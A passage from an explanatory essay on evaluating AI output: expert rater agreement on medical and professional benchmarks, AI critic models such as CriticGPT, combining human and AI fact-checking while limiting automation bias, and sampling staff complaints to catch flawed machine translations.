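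Poorly specified questions caused some of the disagreement. When the conversation lacked necessary information or used ambiguous wording, the odds of a split were about two and a half times as high as when there was no uncertainty, but they were no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Filling gaps in the case before anyone judges it can therefore reduce disagreement, but only slightly, because these gaps explain about 3% of the variation.

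Newer tests use more carefully developed criteria. For *HealthBench Professional*, at least three physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each case in three rounds, which settles many disputes before any rating begins. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes its 525 cases and explains that the score allows for length, because longer answers can influence automated graders. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 outscored physicians who had unlimited time and web access. OpenAI had chosen cases that were difficult for its own models, which should have made it harder for GPT-5.4 to outscore the physicians.

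*MKA* (2026), a test of professional tasks involving several kinds of file, shows how strongly agreement depends on the question. Its experts checked, for example, whether a calculated value was within tolerance or whether a required field was present.

| What experts judged | Agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect |
|---|---|
| Chemical syntheses, on four broad qualities | 0.13 to 0.24 |
| Medical answers, against written criteria | about 0.4 |
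| Professional work, by overall preference | about 0.4 |
| Professional work, by objective checks | 0.996 |

The formulas behind these figures differ slightly, so only the large gaps matter. The evaluation with the most agreement isn't necessarily the best. An accountant and a bookkeeper will agree that a report has a total in the right cell, and may both know that the report is useless. Criteria written in advance also can't cover a danger that nobody foresaw. An evaluator can reduce this risk by adding an open question, such as whether the rater would send the answer to a patient, and having someone check any objection that the criteria don't cover.

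### AI reviewers that point out flaws

McAleese and colleagues trained a model, CriticGPT, to review code. They compared its reviews with those of the contractors who supplied training data for ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs inserted into the code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters who did not know the source preferred CriticGPT's reviews to the contractors' in 63% of cases.

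CriticGPT also raised many more false alarms and trivial objections than people did. When contractors started from its review and could delete or add comments, they found more real problems than contractors working alone, but no more than CriticGPT alone. They raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone, so in this experiment people improved the review mainly by removing bad objections.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors rechecked the answer using its review, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem seriously lowered the answer's quality. When a second contractor re-rated answers that had been called flawless without seeing a review, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. The gap is partly because the critic picked out the answers most likely to be bad. Contractors may also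 have accepted some objections because they sounded convincing. The other 76% of the critic's reports did not lead to a serious downgrade, so acting on every report would have meant rejecting many good answers.

Later research on other tasks suggests how to offer such help without creating automation bias. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people checking whether 1,918 sentences by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI checker that searched the web judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and an average person 75.1%. But on 280 sentences where the AI was unsure, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

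Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when people also saw the search results and quotations that the AI had found. Showing them its verdict, reasoning and confidence made them rely on it too much. But as people became better at the task, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. The participants were members of the public recruited online, so specialists might reach that point sooner.

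If the work is divided this way, nobody would check the 1,638 sentences where the AI was confident, and at these rates it would be wrong about roughly 125 of them. An evaluator should therefore also send people a random sample of the confident verdicts.

Dong and colleagues planted errors in some of an AI system's feedback on teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos alone, then again after seeing the AI's scores and reasons. They were warned that the AI could be wrong but did not know about the planted errors. Between a planted error and a correct score, they reported agreeing more with the correct score 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the feedback had no planted errors, the average error in their own scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on a five-point scale. However, the person who set the correct scores had also seen the AI's comments, which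 may have made the assisted ratings look more accurate.

For the leaflets, a translator could record a verdict alone, then see which passages an AI reviewer flagged as doubtful, but not its conclusions, and revise the verdict if necessary. This takes longer than starting from the AI's review, but it records what the translator caught alone. Planting errors in the AI's suggestions can show whether the translator still checks them.

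### Complaints from people who use the output every day

An evaluation tests one version of a machine on one set of work. After that, the people who use its output daily will notice changes first, and an organisation can check a sample of their complaints.

Suppose staff use a machine for 20,000 translations a month and complain about 400 of them. A checker examines a random 50 of the 400 and a random 200 of the rest, mixed together so that the complaints don't influence the verdicts. Thirty of the 50 and four of the 200 have real flaws.

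| | Translations | Flawed in the sample | Estimated number flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a complaint | 400 | 60% | 240 |
| Without a complaint | 19,600 | 2% | 392 |

The complaints are right far more often than chance, but most of the flawed translations drew no complaint. The 392 is a rough figure, because four flaws in a sample of 200 translations are consistent with anything from about 100 to 1,000 flaws in the rest. The checker should therefore keep adding to the sample every month.

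A record of how often each person's complaints prove right helps the organisation decide which complaints to check first. A short record can mislead, because someone whose only two complaints were both confirmed may just have been lucky. One simple remedy is to add ten imaginary complaints to everyone's record, counting six of them as correct to match the overall rate of 60%.

| Person's record | Raw success rate | Adjusted rate |
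|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 confirmed | 100% | 67% |
| 12 of 15 confirmed | 80% | 72% |
| 3 of 30 confirmed | 10% | 23% |

The organisation should still check a few complaints from the person at the bottom, who may be the only one looking for a certain kind of flaw. It should also keep separate records for each kind of flaw, because a person can be a good judge of one kind and a poor judge of another.

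People will report only what they are sure of if a mistaken complaint can hurt them. The record of complaints should therefore have no effect on pay or discipline, and complaints should go to someone other than the manager who chose the machine. Each person could report under a code name, so that the organisation can keep a record of their complaints without revealing who they are. Staff also need paid time to mark and explain flaws. An organisation can learn from a lack of complaints only if all this was already in place.

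When complaints are easy to file, there can be more than anyone can check, as curl's maintainers found when they paid for bug reports. Asking for the exact passage and the reason it is wrong discourages careless complaints and takes little effort for someone who has found a real flaw. If there are still too many, the organisation can check a random sample and publish the share that proved right, so that staff and managers can discuss the same figure.
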